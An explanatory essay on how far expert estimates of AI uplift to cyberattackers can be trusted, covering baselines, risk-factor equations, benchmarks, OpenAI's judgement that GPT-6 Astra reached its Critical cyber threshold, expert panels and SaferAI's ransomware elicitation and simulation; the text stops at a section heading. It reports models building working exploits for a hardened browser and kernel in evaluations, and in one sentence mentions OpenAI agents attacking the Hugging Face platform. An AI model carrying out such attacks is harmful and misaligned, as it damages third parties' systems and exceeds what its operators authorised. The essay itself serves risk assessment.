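# How Much to Trust Expert Estimates of AI Uplift to Cyberattackers

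## What an uplift estimate is and where it is used

In AI safety, *uplift* is how much more an attacker can achieve with AI than without it. Estimates of uplift can be expressed in words or numbers. AI companies use them to decide whether a new model needs extra safeguards before release, and governments and researchers use them to predict how much damage AI-assisted cyberattacks will do. Many estimates rely on experts in computer security or AI, who look at what a model can do and judge how much it would help an attacker.

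Assessors turn to experts because nobody can observe uplift directly. A criminal group breaks into a hospital network either with a language model's help or without it, and nobody can rerun the attack the other way to compare. An investigator who finds AI-written code afterwards knows the attackers used AI, but can't tell whether, without it, they would have got in just as quickly, later, or not at all. Records of past incidents help only partly. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, a paper from the AI risk organisation SaferAI, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) judged reports of AI-related incidents too scarce to support solid statistics, and pointed out that an incident with an old model may reveal little about a new one.

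### Baselines and the four factors

Every uplift estimate needs a *baseline*, which is the level of success, attack volume or damage that the assessor assumes when AI gives no meaningful help. Suppose two experts agree that a certain gang using a certain model would get into a certain kind of company 30% of the time. If one thinks the gang would succeed 20% of the time without the model and the other thinks 5%, the first will estimate that the model makes success 1.5 times as likely, and the second will estimate six times. Their uplift estimates differ by a factor of four only because their baselines differ.

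Baselines are hard to establish. Murray and colleagues build theirs from historical attack rates, case studies and incident reports, and then have a specialist review each scenario. But data from before attackers had AI is getting older, software and defences have changed since then, and some of the attackers in any recent statistics were probably already using AI. Defenders also have AI. A comparison that gives the attacker a new model and leaves the defender with the tools of 2021 will make the model look more dangerous than one in which both sides have it. The definition of uplift doesn't specify which comparison to make, so an assessor has to state it.

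Help to one attacker is also a different quantity from growth in total harm, and it's easy to slide from one to the other. A short equation connects them, and Murray and colleagues use a more detailed version of it:

*annual harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success*

Each of the four quantities is a *risk factor*, and an explicit calculation that combines them is a *risk model*. In an invented example, 100 attackers each make ten attempts a year, succeed 2% of the time and do $500,000 of damage per success. That comes to 1,000 attempts, 20 successes and $10 million of damage a year. If a tool lets them all make ten times as many attempts, annual damage rises to $100 million, even though the attackers are no more skilful and still succeed 2% of the time.

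Or suppose that AI raises each of the four factors by 50%, which an expert might well call a moderate increase. Together, the four increases multiply the $10 million by about five (1.5⁴ ≈ 5.06), to roughly $51 million.

The factors also interact, so tracking only one of them can be misleading. Suppose AI brings in 100 more attackers who would never have tried without it, and they succeed in only 1% of their attempts. Successful attacks rise from 20 a year to 30, but the average success rate falls from 2% to 1.5%, so attackers would seem to have got worse to someone tracking only the success rate.

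Murray and colleagues take a related distinction from earlier research by Rodriguez and colleagues, who separated AI that makes attacks better, AI that makes them more numerous, and AI that makes new kinds of attack possible. If a panel is asked only "how much does this model help attackers?", each expert may have a different one of these effects in mind, so experts who seem to disagree about AI may only be interpreting the question differently.

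### Attackers, tests and forecasters

An uplift estimate depends heavily on which attacker the expert has in mind. A common way to classify attackers is the scale of *operational capacity levels* from RAND, an American research organisation. It runs from OC1, the amateur efforts of hobbyist hackers, to OC5, the top-priority operations of the most capable states. A model that makes an OC1 attacker competent may only save an OC5 team time. A model can also help skilled attackers more than amateurs, if only specialists know how to use its output. An uplift estimate is therefore hard to use if it doesn't specify the attacker's level.

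The most plentiful evidence about AI models comes from *benchmarks*, fixed sets of tasks that researchers use to score what a model can do. Many security benchmarks consist of *capture-the-flag challenges*, in which solving a technical problem reveals a hidden string that proves success. Benchmarks are cheap to run and anyone can repeat them on the next model, but they go out of date very fast. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) gives OpenAI's own scores on one such exercise, which rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the company had retired its internal capture-the-flag test because models had saturated it, meaning they scored so close to the maximum that the test could no longer distinguish between them. An expert who based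 a view of AI on the 2025 scores was therefore out of date within months.

A benchmark score measures only the model's performance on the test, so someone still has to judge how much a model that scores 76% would help a ransomware gang.

A *controlled uplift study* approximates a comparison that can't be observed in the real world. The experimenters assign people, usually at random, to work with or without AI, and the group without AI provides a measured baseline. Such studies take time and money, and Murray and colleagues add that the evidence from each study applies to one model and soon becomes obsolete. An experiment can show how often and how quickly participants succeed, but not how many people would take up crime because the work had become easier.

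Assessors fill the remaining gaps with judgement. *Expert elicitation* is a structured procedure for obtaining numerical judgements from experts, along with their uncertainty. To decide whether to trust these numbers, assessors would want to know the experts' *calibration*, which is how well their stated confidence matches the results. If a well-calibrated person calls a hundred different things 80% likely, about 80 of them happen. Checking calibration takes many questions with known answers, and uplift questions rarely have them because nobody sees the attack that would have happened without AI. Assessors can instead look at how the same kinds of people have done on questions that did resolve. One such group is *superforecasters*, people with a record of high accuracy in scored forecasting tournaments, who may have no special knowledge of computer security.

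### When a developer says a model has crossed the line

The estimates with the most immediate consequences are the ones AI developers make about their own models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have safety frameworks, and Murray and colleagues describe the common design: the company sets capability thresholds, attaches safeguards to each, and tests its models to see which thresholds they have reached. Murray and colleagues object that these thresholds cover only what a model can do, which is the source of a risk, and not how much harm would follow.

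OpenAI supplies the fullest recent example. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a model at the High level until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks, and at the Critical level it requires safeguards during development as well. An internal group of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, oversees the framework and makes recommendations. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

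- It can find previously unknown flaws ("zero-days") of every severity and turn them into working exploits, in many hardened real-world critical systems, without human intervention.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack from start to finish against hardened targets, given only a high-level goal.

"Many", "hardened" and "critical" all need somebody to interpret them, so even a perfect set of test results would leave work for judgement.

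On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in its model GPT-6 Astra. It cited internal evaluations from the previous few days "in addition to expert assessments", but did not name the experts or say what it had asked them. After more testing, it announced on September 1 in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was the first OpenAI model to meet the Critical threshold.

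The first, weaker judgement already led OpenAI to take substantial precautions. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) describes how the company extended monitoring to every use of Astra with tools, which took computing power equal to roughly 20% of the amount being monitored. Many training and evaluation jobs were still on hold until they met stricter security requirements. Some of these measures were also a response to a separate incident in which OpenAI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, so they can't be attributed entirely to the Astra estimate.

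The system card, the safety document that OpenAI published with the model two days later, describes the experts' work in much more detail. OpenAI's own specialists set Astra to work on a browser and an operating-system kernel, both widely used and hardened. They supervised for safety and checked the results, but the rules did not allow them to offer ideas or steer the research. Astra had a working exploit for the browser after 29 hours. The specialists then found that this build lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to try again on the official release, which took another 12 hours. The kernel took less than 12 hours.

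An outside company, Irregular, ran its own tests. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the hardest class.

OpenAI's experts saw a model defeat hardened software, while Irregular saw it fail against the best-protected targets. These results can probably be reconciled, since the targets differed and the threshold doesn't require success everywhere, but OpenAI doesn't explain how. In the card, OpenAI gives the test results and then the conclusion, without stating how many systems counted as "many", how much weight Irregular's negative finding got, or whether any expert dissented.

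In the biology chapter of the same card, OpenAI gives an indicative cut-off score of 0.60 for one protein-prediction test, which it chose after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra scored 0.40. Readers can dispute the cut-off because OpenAI states it. In the cyber chapter, OpenAI lists benchmark scores but doesn't say what score would have been decisive. It suspects that Astra's memory of old vulnerabilities inflated one of them, a score of 100% on a test called ExploitBench.

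It is debatable whether any of this is an uplift estimate, because the Critical threshold describes a model acting alone, with no human attacker and so no baseline. But a model that can carry out an attack without help would also provide uplift. An OC1 amateur with unrestricted access would gain nearly everything the model can do, while an OC5 state team that could already carry out the attack would gain speed and save money. The public would get whatever uplift remains after the model's refusals and OpenAI's monitoring.

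OpenAI comes much closer to an uplift question in the card's section on threat modelling. It considers three kinds of disaster: a self-spreading exploit against a widely used system, disruption of industrial controls or other critical infrastructure, and a break-in to the international financial system with losses in the billions. For each, OpenAI assessed whether Astra reduces the expertise, time, cost or effort that attackers need, whether they are well-resourced groups or smaller ones. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* defines the risk similarly, as lower barriers to entry for malicious actors or greater impact from their attacks, which correspond loosely to the first and last factors of the equation. The card gives no numerical answers to these questions. OpenAI describes this section as a public summary of an internal report, some of which it withholds because the details could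 help attackers. That is a reasonable ground for keeping exploits secret, but a weaker one for not disclosing how a group of experts combined their opinions.

Later tests have supported the claim about raw capability. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a simulated company network that the institute's staff had designed and reviewed for security, with no deliberate way in. The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, solved the network in all 12 runs. So OpenAI's experts were probably right that Astra-class models are very capable attackers. The test was not designed to measure how much more harm real attackers will do with them.

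Outsiders can rarely run such checks. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, surveyed 111 national security experts in 2026. A key finding, according to Cybersecurity Dive, was that the US government cannot verify the claims of frontier AI labs.

### Panels

Official and academic panels are more independent of the product. They also tend to answer broader questions, and the two most prominent panels of 2026 answered questions that were quite different from uplift.

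The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, engineering and medicine, published *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) as a "rapid expert consultation", a short format meant to inform decisions soon. Its task statement covers, among other things, how AI might shift the balance between offence and defence, how automation changes the scale of operations, and what metrics could track the attacker's or defender's advantage, given that reliable ones don't exist. The report concludes that AI will probably favour attackers in the near term. The reasoning in its summary is qualitative. AI can easily reduce the steps and time needed to find flaws, write exploits and deceive people. Defensive work such as checking alerts, coordinating teams and installing fixes is harder to speed up, because it has to fit around organisations that must keep running.

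It's a good argument, and clear enough for a reader to dispute. Someone might object that AI could speed up the writing and testing of fixes just as much, and the consultation itself predicts that AI will strengthen defence over the longer term. But the summary gives only the direction of the effect. "Likely to favor attackers" could describe a 10% rise in annual damage or a tenfold rise. The summary may omit a number because, as the document also notes, no widely accepted framework exists for evaluating AI's cyber capabilities.

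The title page lists three authors, Bliss, England and Vigna. Two are at universities, and the third is a member of the National Academy of Engineering who works at Datica Research. The National Academies acknowledgements name five outside specialists who gave input, including a Google researcher and the retired admiral who heads Texas Cyber Command, and five reviewers. The reviewers were not asked to endorse the conclusions and didn't see the final draft. The acknowledgements don't record who held which view, so they don't show whether the contributors agreed. The format excludes formal findings, and the three authors are responsible for the content, so citing the document as what "the National Academies found" overstates its institutional backing.

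The other panel was far larger and did produce numbers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports on 272 international experts who rated 24 AI risks over three rounds in late 2025. It was a *Delphi study*, in which experts estimate separately, see the group's answers and reasons, and then revise. According to MIT's summary site, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the experts spread their probability for each risk over five grades of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, across ten areas of harm such as financial loss and damage to infrastructure. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage by 2030. They did this for two futures. In "business as usual", organisations and governments take no further AI-specific precautions, and in "pragmatic mitigations" they make cost-effective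 efforts to reduce the risks.

The panel rated weapons and cyberattacks among the five most severe risks, and its mean probability of catastrophe from them was above 10% in both futures. If the danger were the same each year, 10% over five years would mean about 2% a year.

This figure covers cyberattacks together with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, autonomous weapons and other mass harm, so it is easy to misread as an estimate of cyber uplift. An expert who worried only about engineered pandemics and one who worried only about power grids could have given the same answer. Both futures also contain AI, so the gap between them measures what the experts think precautions would achieve, and there is no future without AI to serve as a baseline. The panel drew on people from every area of AI risk, including corporate risk managers, professors and policymakers, so many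 of them were presumably not security specialists. MIT is more open than OpenAI. Its site publishes the scenarios, the definitions, the spread of answers and some of the experts' comments, and refers readers to the full paper for the method, so a reader can see fairly well how the panel arrived at its figure.

### Risk models

Quantitative risk models use uplift estimates most directly, because the calculation needs a value for each factor with and without AI. In SaferAI's version, the experts consider an imaginary AI model that can solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty, and estimate, for example, how likely a crime group with full access to it would be to develop a particular kind of malware. Murray and colleagues publish the form of the question, the order of the steps and the rule for turning answers into annual damage, so an outsider can see where each judgement enters the calculation.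 But the question is much stranger than any that OpenAI or MIT put to their experts, because the experts must picture a model they have never used, infer its general abilities from one hard task, and put a probability on what criminals would do with it.

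## How a panel is questioned

SaferAI put questions of this kind to human experts in 2025 and published the results that December in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). The paper models nine kinds of cyberattack, but the human panel worked on only one, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized firm. For the other eight, SaferAI had a language model play the experts.

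In the ransomware scenario, a crime group attacks a firm that has 75 to 250 employees and handles basic security well. The group has about ten people and around $1 million, which puts it at OC3, the middle of RAND's scale. The attackers get in through a flaw in one of the firm's internet-facing systems, copy its data, encrypt its files and demand a ransom.

SaferAI had already tried the approach on a small scale. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), it linked scores on one benchmark to a single probability in a risk model, and suggested that later studies might use more participants and longer discussions. The December study covered ten risk factors instead of one.

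### Nine experts, fifty questions each

SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts who had a track record in the field or had taken part in similar studies, and nine accepted. Murray and colleagues call them a convenience sample, meaning people who were available rather than a group chosen to represent the profession. The panel was also small enough that one person answering 90 percentage points above everyone else would raise the average by ten points. *Co‐designing and building an expert‐elicited non‐parametric Bayesian network model*, a study that used expert judgement to model the spread of a parasite, recommends a large and diverse group, though it bases this on experience and common sense.

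The workload may have put people off. Each expert had to estimate ten risk factors at five levels of AI capability, giving four numbers and a written reason for each of the 50 combinations. There were two rounds, so a full response contained 400 numbers. Murray and colleagues say this kind of study takes weeks or months. They had already shortened the list of risk factors by leaving out every step that attackers complete at least 85% of the time without AI, since AI could add little there.

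SaferAI tied each factor to one of two benchmarks, Cybench or BountyBench. Cybench is a set of capture-the-flag challenges, and BountyBench is a set of real flaws from bug bounty programmes, in which companies pay outsiders to report weaknesses in their software. The table gives SaferAI's baseline for each factor as a low (5th percentile), most likely and high (95th percentile) value.

| Risk factor | Baseline without AI | Benchmark |
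|---|---|---|
| Number of crime groups | 1 / 10 / 40 | BountyBench |
| Attempts per group per year | 75 / 200 / 500 | BountyBench |
| Chance of getting in | 25% / 60% / 90% | BountyBench |
| Chance of running their own code | 20% / 50% / 90% | BountyBench |
| Chance of gaining higher privileges | 25% / 70% / 90% | BountyBench |
| Chance of spreading through the network | 50% / 65% / 80% | Cybench |
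| Chance of successfully encrypting files | 60% / 80% / 90% | Cybench |
| Chance that the victim pays | 15% / 30% / 50% | Cybench |
| Ransom per attack, averaged over payers and non-payers | $50,000 / $165,000 / $400,000 | Cybench |
| Recovery cost per attack | $0.3m / $0.65m / $1.5m | Cybench |

The baselines are less certain than they look in a table. To get ten crime groups, SaferAI started with an estimated 700 "affiliates", crews that use ransomware supplied by larger criminal operators. It assumed that roughly 200 of them are ten-person groups, that 40% of those attack firms of this size, that 40% of the remainder both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of those left break in through a software flaw. SaferAI rounded the result, about nine, to ten. Its three rough calculations of attempts per year gave 150, 350 and 400, and it chose 200 because it trusted the lowest one most.

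A specialist reviews each baseline, and SaferAI tested this review by planting errors. In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues describe falsifying three of twelve probabilities, rewriting the reasoning to match, and warning the reviewer that some values might be false. They raised the chance of attackers running their own code from 50% to 85%, which the reviewer thought was probably a little high, proposing 60% instead. They raised the chance of gaining higher privileges from 70% to 90%, which the reviewer also found a little high. They cut the chance of collecting the firm's data from 90% to 25%, but the reviewer didn't expect the attackers to have much trouble with this step.

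Murray and colleagues conclude that the process works as planned, at least in cybersecurity. The reviewer objected in the right direction all three times, which is encouraging. But this was only one reviewer, who was looking for errors, and two of the three objections were mild. The proposed 60% also lies between the original figure and the false one. That may have been the reviewer's honest view, or the false figure may have biased it upwards, an effect psychologists call *anchoring*. Murray and colleagues list anchoring as a risk of giving reviewers a finished baseline.

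### Separate answers, then a discussion

In a Delphi study, the experts give their first answers separately so that nobody can follow the most senior person. SaferAI used a modified version called the *IDEA protocol* (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate). *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process* mentions earlier uses in conservation, biosecurity and intelligence analysis.

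In the first stage, each of the nine experts received the full risk model, the benchmark tasks and background material, and answered alone. Since security specialists may have little practice with probabilities, SaferAI also gave them forecasting advice and some simple calibration exercises. It then collected the answers and looked for the factors on which the experts differed most. At this point it summarised the group's answers by their median, so that one extreme answer wouldn't distort the summary. Superforecasters then ran an online discussion and pressed the experts on their reasons. Afterwards the experts answered everything again, alone, with a summary of the discussion.

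The experts did not have to change their answers or agree with each other. SaferAI combined the second-round answers by calculation instead of keeping the group talking until it settled on one number. That kind of discussion gives an advantage to whoever argues most confidently, but *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* reports that more confident individuals are no more accurate on average.

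Experts still have good reason to talk to each other. *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* notes that members of a group can share information and cross-examine each other's reasoning. An expert on ransomware may know why gangs avoid certain targets, while an expert on language models may know which benchmark tasks are easier than they look. If they don't talk, each has to guess what the other knows.

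### Why the best guess comes third

For every factor and capability level, SaferAI asked four questions in this order:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies within your range?

Each expert is asked for the lowest value first, then the highest, and then a best guess. Giving the lowest value makes the expert look for reasons why attackers would fail, such as a firm that monitors its systems well. Giving the highest makes the expert look for reasons why they would succeed. The expert has then considered both before choosing a best guess. A person who starts with a best guess of 70% tends to build the range around that number, and might offer 65% to 75% without thinking much about how the estimate could be wrong.

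The fourth question is another way to deal with overconfidence. People asked for a range that is 90% likely to contain the truth tend to make it too narrow, so the IDEA protocol has the expert choose a range first and then judge how likely it is to contain the truth. Someone who has written 50% to 80% can admit to being only 60% sure of it. The ranges then carry different levels of confidence, which SaferAI has to allow for when it fits curves to the answers.

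Murray and colleagues rely on a 2018 practical guide to the protocol, by Hemming and others, for the claim that the format reduces bias. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) say in a case study, *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, that structured approaches have been shown to improve expert judgement. They blame the slow uptake of these approaches in natural resource management on a lack of practical examples. Support also comes from psychology and the social sciences, where groups using the protocol have made accurate predictions about which published findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the work.

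This is decent evidence for the protocol as a whole, but weaker evidence about how much the order of the questions contributes, since the same groups also benefited from discussion and averaging. The replication forecasts could also be checked by running the studies again. Nobody can do that for the success rate of a ransomware gang with a hypothetical AI model, so the evidence for IDEA in this setting is indirect. It gives a reason to prefer these answers to ones that SaferAI might have collected by email, but it doesn't show how far off they are.

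### From a solved puzzle to a break-in

One factor the experts estimate is the chance that a crime group gets in after finding a firm with a vulnerable system. Without AI, the group succeeds 60% of the time. One of the five BountyBench tasks for this factor involves a flaw in Gunicorn, a web server program, and SaferAI ranks the task 42nd in difficulty out of 47. The expert has to imagine a model that solves this task and all easier ones more than nine times out of ten and usually fails at anything harder. The expert then estimates how often the group would get in if it had unrestricted access to that model.

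The expert first has to work out what else such a model could do. Murray and colleagues encourage this by asking experts to think about the model's broader abilities instead of the particular skill that the task requires. The expert then has to consider why the criminals currently fail 40% of the time. A model that understands software flaws could help a lot if their attack code is unreliable, but it may help much less if the firm's defences block them.

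An expert's estimate depends heavily on why they think attacks fail and how many of those failures they think the model would prevent. To use invented numbers, suppose one expert thinks that unreliable code causes half of the failures and that the model would fix half of those cases, which raises the success rate from 60% to 70%. Another expert thinks that unreliable code causes three quarters of the failures and that the model would fix all of those cases, which raises it to 90%. The two could still agree completely about what the model can do. The benchmark score doesn't show why ransomware gangs fail, so experts have to judge that from their knowledge of crime.

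The expert also has to average over gangs of varying skill and firms with varying defences. The panel generally agreed that models limited to the easier tasks would hardly help attackers get in. They expected success to jump at some point and then level off, possibly close to 100%, because the later tasks involve the sort of flaw that lets attackers in. The panel also discussed whether the Gunicorn task might provide more uplift than harder tasks that were less relevant to this kind of attack. This can't happen under SaferAI's rules, since a model that solves a harder task can also solve the Gunicorn one. The mistake is understandable, but it suggests that the rules are hard to keep in mind when applying them 50 times.

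The chance of getting in is one of the factors better matched to a benchmark. For the chance that the victim pays, SaferAI used Cybench because it includes cryptography, and the quality of the encryption may affect the negotiation. SaferAI conceded that neither benchmark was ideal for ransom negotiations. The experts therefore had to estimate a company's willingness to pay criminals from a model's skill at cryptographic puzzles. Many of them found it hard to generalise that far, and this was among the probabilities on which they disagreed most. One argument was that the abilities of older models rose together, so a model that was good at coding was probably also good at negotiating, whereas newer training methods can produce a model that is excellent at technical work and not much better at writing. If that's right, technical benchmarks are now a worse guide to persuasion than they used to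 be.

Real models don't solve tasks in order of difficulty, which causes a further problem. The best BountyBench result available to SaferAI came from OpenAI's Codex with the o3 model, which had found five of the flaws, at places 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 in the ranking. SaferAI added these places up to get 113, then found the longest run of tasks, starting from the easiest, whose places add up to no more than that. The first 14 add up to 105 and the first 15 to 120, so SaferAI treated Codex as a model that solves only tasks 1 to 14. Codex had solved only two of those 14 tasks, along with three much harder ones.

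The human panel had only five of the tasks, so SaferAI had to use the nearest one below place 14. It chose a flaw in a program called LibreChat. But the paper's appendix puts this flaw at place 13 in the text and at place 16 in a table. If the table is right, SaferAI should have used a task at place 3 under its own rule, and the panel's figures for "current" AI belong to a more capable model. This would not change the experts' answers, only which real model each answer applies to.

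Murray and colleagues know that benchmarks are an imperfect substitute for controlled uplift studies. Some of those studies are impossible, though, because nobody can run a realistic trial with OC5 spies or test a model that doesn't exist yet. A panel that has answered for five capability levels has covered such models too, which is an advantage when models change every few months. But the experts had the least experience to draw on when answering about the most capable models, which matter most for safety.

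### Where the nine disagreed

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of crime groups or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. As the benchmark tasks got harder, their disagreement grew for quantities but stayed roughly the same for probabilities.

Murray and colleagues point out that security experts' estimates may vary less for the steps of an attack than for the number of crime groups because a probability can't go above 100%. If attackers already get in 60% of the time, even a perfect model can only multiply their success by 1.67. For encrypting files, where the baseline is 80%, the limit is 1.25. The number of crime groups has no such limit, so one expert can say 12 and another 100. The experts may be just as unsure about the probabilities, so their closer agreement doesn't show that they understand the steps of an attack better than the economics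 of crime, though that may be true.

The discussion of the number of groups does suggest real disagreement, and much of it had little to do with AI. Some experts argued that the hardest part of becoming a ransomware affiliate isn't technical. LockBit, once the most active ransomware operation, asked its affiliates for a one-bitcoin deposit, and a model that writes good code doesn't help with that. Others thought newcomers could do without an operator by reusing old, freely available ransomware code. The reply was that a gang needs a reputation, because victims have to believe its threats. A third possibility was that existing groups would switch to this type of attack, which would raise the number without adding any new criminals.

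The experts who expected a large increase in attempts per year pointed to the time that AI would save on technical work. The sceptics asked whether gangs would want to carry out that many more attacks, since each one adds to the risk of attracting attention. Murray and colleagues note that this was hard to take into account. It depends on how criminals weigh money against prison, which even a perfect benchmark of hacking skill wouldn't measure.

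Estimates also rose more steeply with task difficulty for the BountyBench factors than for the Cybench ones. BountyBench may be more relevant to its factors, or the five tasks that SaferAI picked from it may cover a wider range of difficulty. In the second case, the steeper rise would come from the choice of tasks and would be little evidence about AI. Murray and colleagues couldn't determine which explanation was right. They also suspect that the experts' estimates rose so steadily partly because the experts saw all the tasks at once. Anyone who sees five tasks ordered from easy to hard can tell that their estimates are expected to rise.

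In one of the two answers that stood out, an expert's estimate for a factor with AI was only a third of SaferAI's baseline without AI. Taken literally, this means that AI would make attackers much worse off. Murray and colleagues think the expert may have ignored the baseline, which would suggest that experts don't always use all the information in front of them. That's plausible, given that there were 50 sets of answers to fill in.

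But the expert may also have thought that the baseline was wrong. SaferAI asked for the value of each factor with AI, and calculated uplift by comparing the answers with its own baseline. Suppose an expert believes that gangs get in 40% of the time without AI, and that a model would raise this to 60%. The expert writes down 60%, SaferAI compares it with its baseline of 60%, and it finds no uplift, even though the expert believes the model would raise the success rate by half. Asking each expert for a personal baseline as well would reveal such cases, but would require ten more sets of answers.

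The other odd case was an expert who gave identical estimates for one factor at all five capability levels. This could be fatigue, but depending on the factor, it could equally be a considered opinion. Several experts argued that ransom payments depend on company policy and on what the victim can afford, and SaferAI itself suspected that the size of the ransom might have little to do with either benchmark. An expert who believes that should give the same estimate at every level.

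### Agreement with the group

SaferAI had no true values to check the answers against, so it couldn't measure the experts' calibration. Instead, it measured whether experts were less certain when they disagreed with their colleagues.

For each answer, the paper measured the width of the expert's range and the distance between the expert's best guess and the group's average. It then calculated each expert's rank correlation between the two, which is close to 1 if the widest ranges go with the answers furthest from the group and close to 0 if there's no connection. The nine experts scored between 0.08 and 0.8, with an average of 0.38. An expert scoring near 0.8 usually gave a wider range when their best guess was further from the average, while for one scoring near 0.08, the width of the range was almost no guide to whether the others agreed.

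The idea comes from philosophical work on disagreement between peers. If eight equally well-informed colleagues all think you're wrong, you should probably be less sure of yourself. Murray and colleagues take the low scores as a sign that some experts may be consistently overconfident or underconfident, but add that all the experts might be far from the truth.

The measure can lower the score of the most accurate expert. Suppose eight experts put a probability at about 65%, and a ninth, who has spent years investigating ransomware attacks, puts it at 90% with a narrow range. If the truth is 88%, the ninth expert is the most accurate and is right to be confident, yet this answer lowers their score. The other eight may agree only because they have all read the same industry reports. The measure assumes that everyone has the same information, whereas one of the main reasons for assembling a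 panel is that its members know different things. Discussion in a single online workshop will have reduced that difference, but it can't pass on years of experience.

The calculation also uses only the width of the range and ignores the fourth answer, the expert's confidence in that range. It treats an expert who is 55% confident in a range of 60% to 80% as no less certain than one who is 95% confident in it. Some experts with low scores might therefore have expressed their doubts in the confidence figure, as SaferAI had invited them to.

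The scores show that the nine experts used the ranges in very different ways, but not which expert deserves the most trust. This matters for the final risk estimate because a reader will take a narrow range to mean that the expert had good grounds for it, when for some members of this panel it may only reflect a habit of writing narrow ranges.

### Publishing numbers that nobody should use yet

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures to make decisions. They describe the results as illustrative, not as a forecast of real risk in the coming years.

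SaferAI argues mainly that numbers make disagreement precise. If one expert says that AI will "significantly" increase ransomware and another says "moderately", they may or may not disagree, and neither can easily be proved wrong. If SaferAI estimates that there are ten crime groups of a certain kind and a reader has evidence of 60, the reader can correct that figure and see how the other estimates change. SaferAI also hopes that AI will follow nuclear power and aviation, where quantitative risk assessment developed over decades from rough beginnings.

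I think this argument is right about the baselines, where SaferAI shows its working in enough detail for a reader to dispute almost every step. It's weaker for the panel's answers. The appendix summarises what the experts said about each factor, but a reader can't tell which argument led to which estimate.

 

Murray and colleagues consider the results useful for relative comparisons, such as deciding which risks to tackle first. But errors in the estimates can distort a ranking too, unless they all run in the same direction by about the same amount. That is doubtful here, because the experts disagreed far more about some factors than about others. The human panel also covered only one scenario, so any comparison between, say, ransomware and espionage rests on the simulated experts.

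Published numbers can at least be tested. In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues note that one of their OC3 models predicts a substantial rise in ransomware attacks per group once AI can solve all of BountyBench, large enough for companies that track cybercrime to notice. If no such rise appears, something in the model is wrong. A rise would be harder to interpret, because AI models and criminal activity both keep changing and attacks might have increased anyway. Murray and colleagues therefore see more promise in controlled uplift studies, and hope to register their predictions before the results come in.

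## How separate answers become one risk figure

None of SaferAI's nine experts gave a figure for the total damage that AI-assisted ransomware would cause. SaferAI calculated it from their separate answers with a *Monte Carlo simulation*, in which a computer draws random values for the uncertain quantities, works out the result, and repeats this many times. The procedure that Murray and colleagues describe comes down to five steps:

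1. Fit a probability distribution to each answer, so that the computer often draws values the expert thinks likely and rarely draws the others.
2. Pick one of the nine experts at random, with the same chance for each.
3. Draw one value for every risk factor from that expert's distributions.
4. Multiply the values, as in the equation for annual harm.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times and pool the results.

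For probabilities, SaferAI fits a *beta distribution*, which stays between 0 and 1 and can lean to either side. For quantities such as the number of crime groups, it uses a *PERT distribution*, a beta distribution stretched to run from a minimum *a* to a maximum *b* with its peak at *m*. Its mean is

*(a + 4m + b) / 6*

The expert's best guess becomes *m*, because people tend to give the most likely value, rather than the average, as their best guess. The computer then adjusts *a* and *b* until the curve matches the expert's range and stated confidence.

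The mean can differ noticeably from the best guess. SaferAI's baseline for the number of crime groups has a most likely value of 10 and a range of 1 to 40. If 1 and 40 were absolute limits, the mean would be (1 + 4 × 10 + 40) / 6 = 13.5. A range that extends further above the best guess than below it therefore raises the final figure.

A PERT distribution also allows nothing above *b*, which makes it a poor fit for damage, since a few catastrophic attacks may account for much of the total. And the experts' ranges describe their uncertainty about an average, so the spread of the results reflects uncertainty about damage in a typical year, not how bad an unlucky year could be. Murray and colleagues think their method probably underestimates the total where such extremes matter, and would model them separately.

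### One expert at a time

Drawing all the factors from one expert keeps that person's outlook intact. In an invented panel of two, one member thinks AI will double each of four factors, which multiplies annual damage by 16, and the other thinks AI will change nothing. Under SaferAI's method, half of the results are 16 and half are 1, so the mean is 8.5. If the computer picked an expert afresh for each factor, most results would mix the two outlooks and match neither expert's view. The mean would fall to about 5.1, and a 16-fold rise would come up in 6% of draws instead of 50%.

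The method doesn't account for a single doubt that affects all of an expert's estimates. Once the computer has picked an expert and fixed the AI model's benchmark level, it draws each factor separately. For example, an expert may be unsure whether skill at benchmark tasks carries over to real attacks. If it does, all four factors double; otherwise, none do. Drawing the factors separately treats this as four unrelated doubts, which mostly cancel out, so the top of the pooled range comes out too low.

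Murray and colleagues mention statistical tools for linking the factors but don't use them, for simplicity. They also leave out any link between the success rate and the number of attackers, though easier attacks would probably attract more people. No method of sampling from the nine experts' estimates can correct a mistake that all nine share.

### Small errors in many factors

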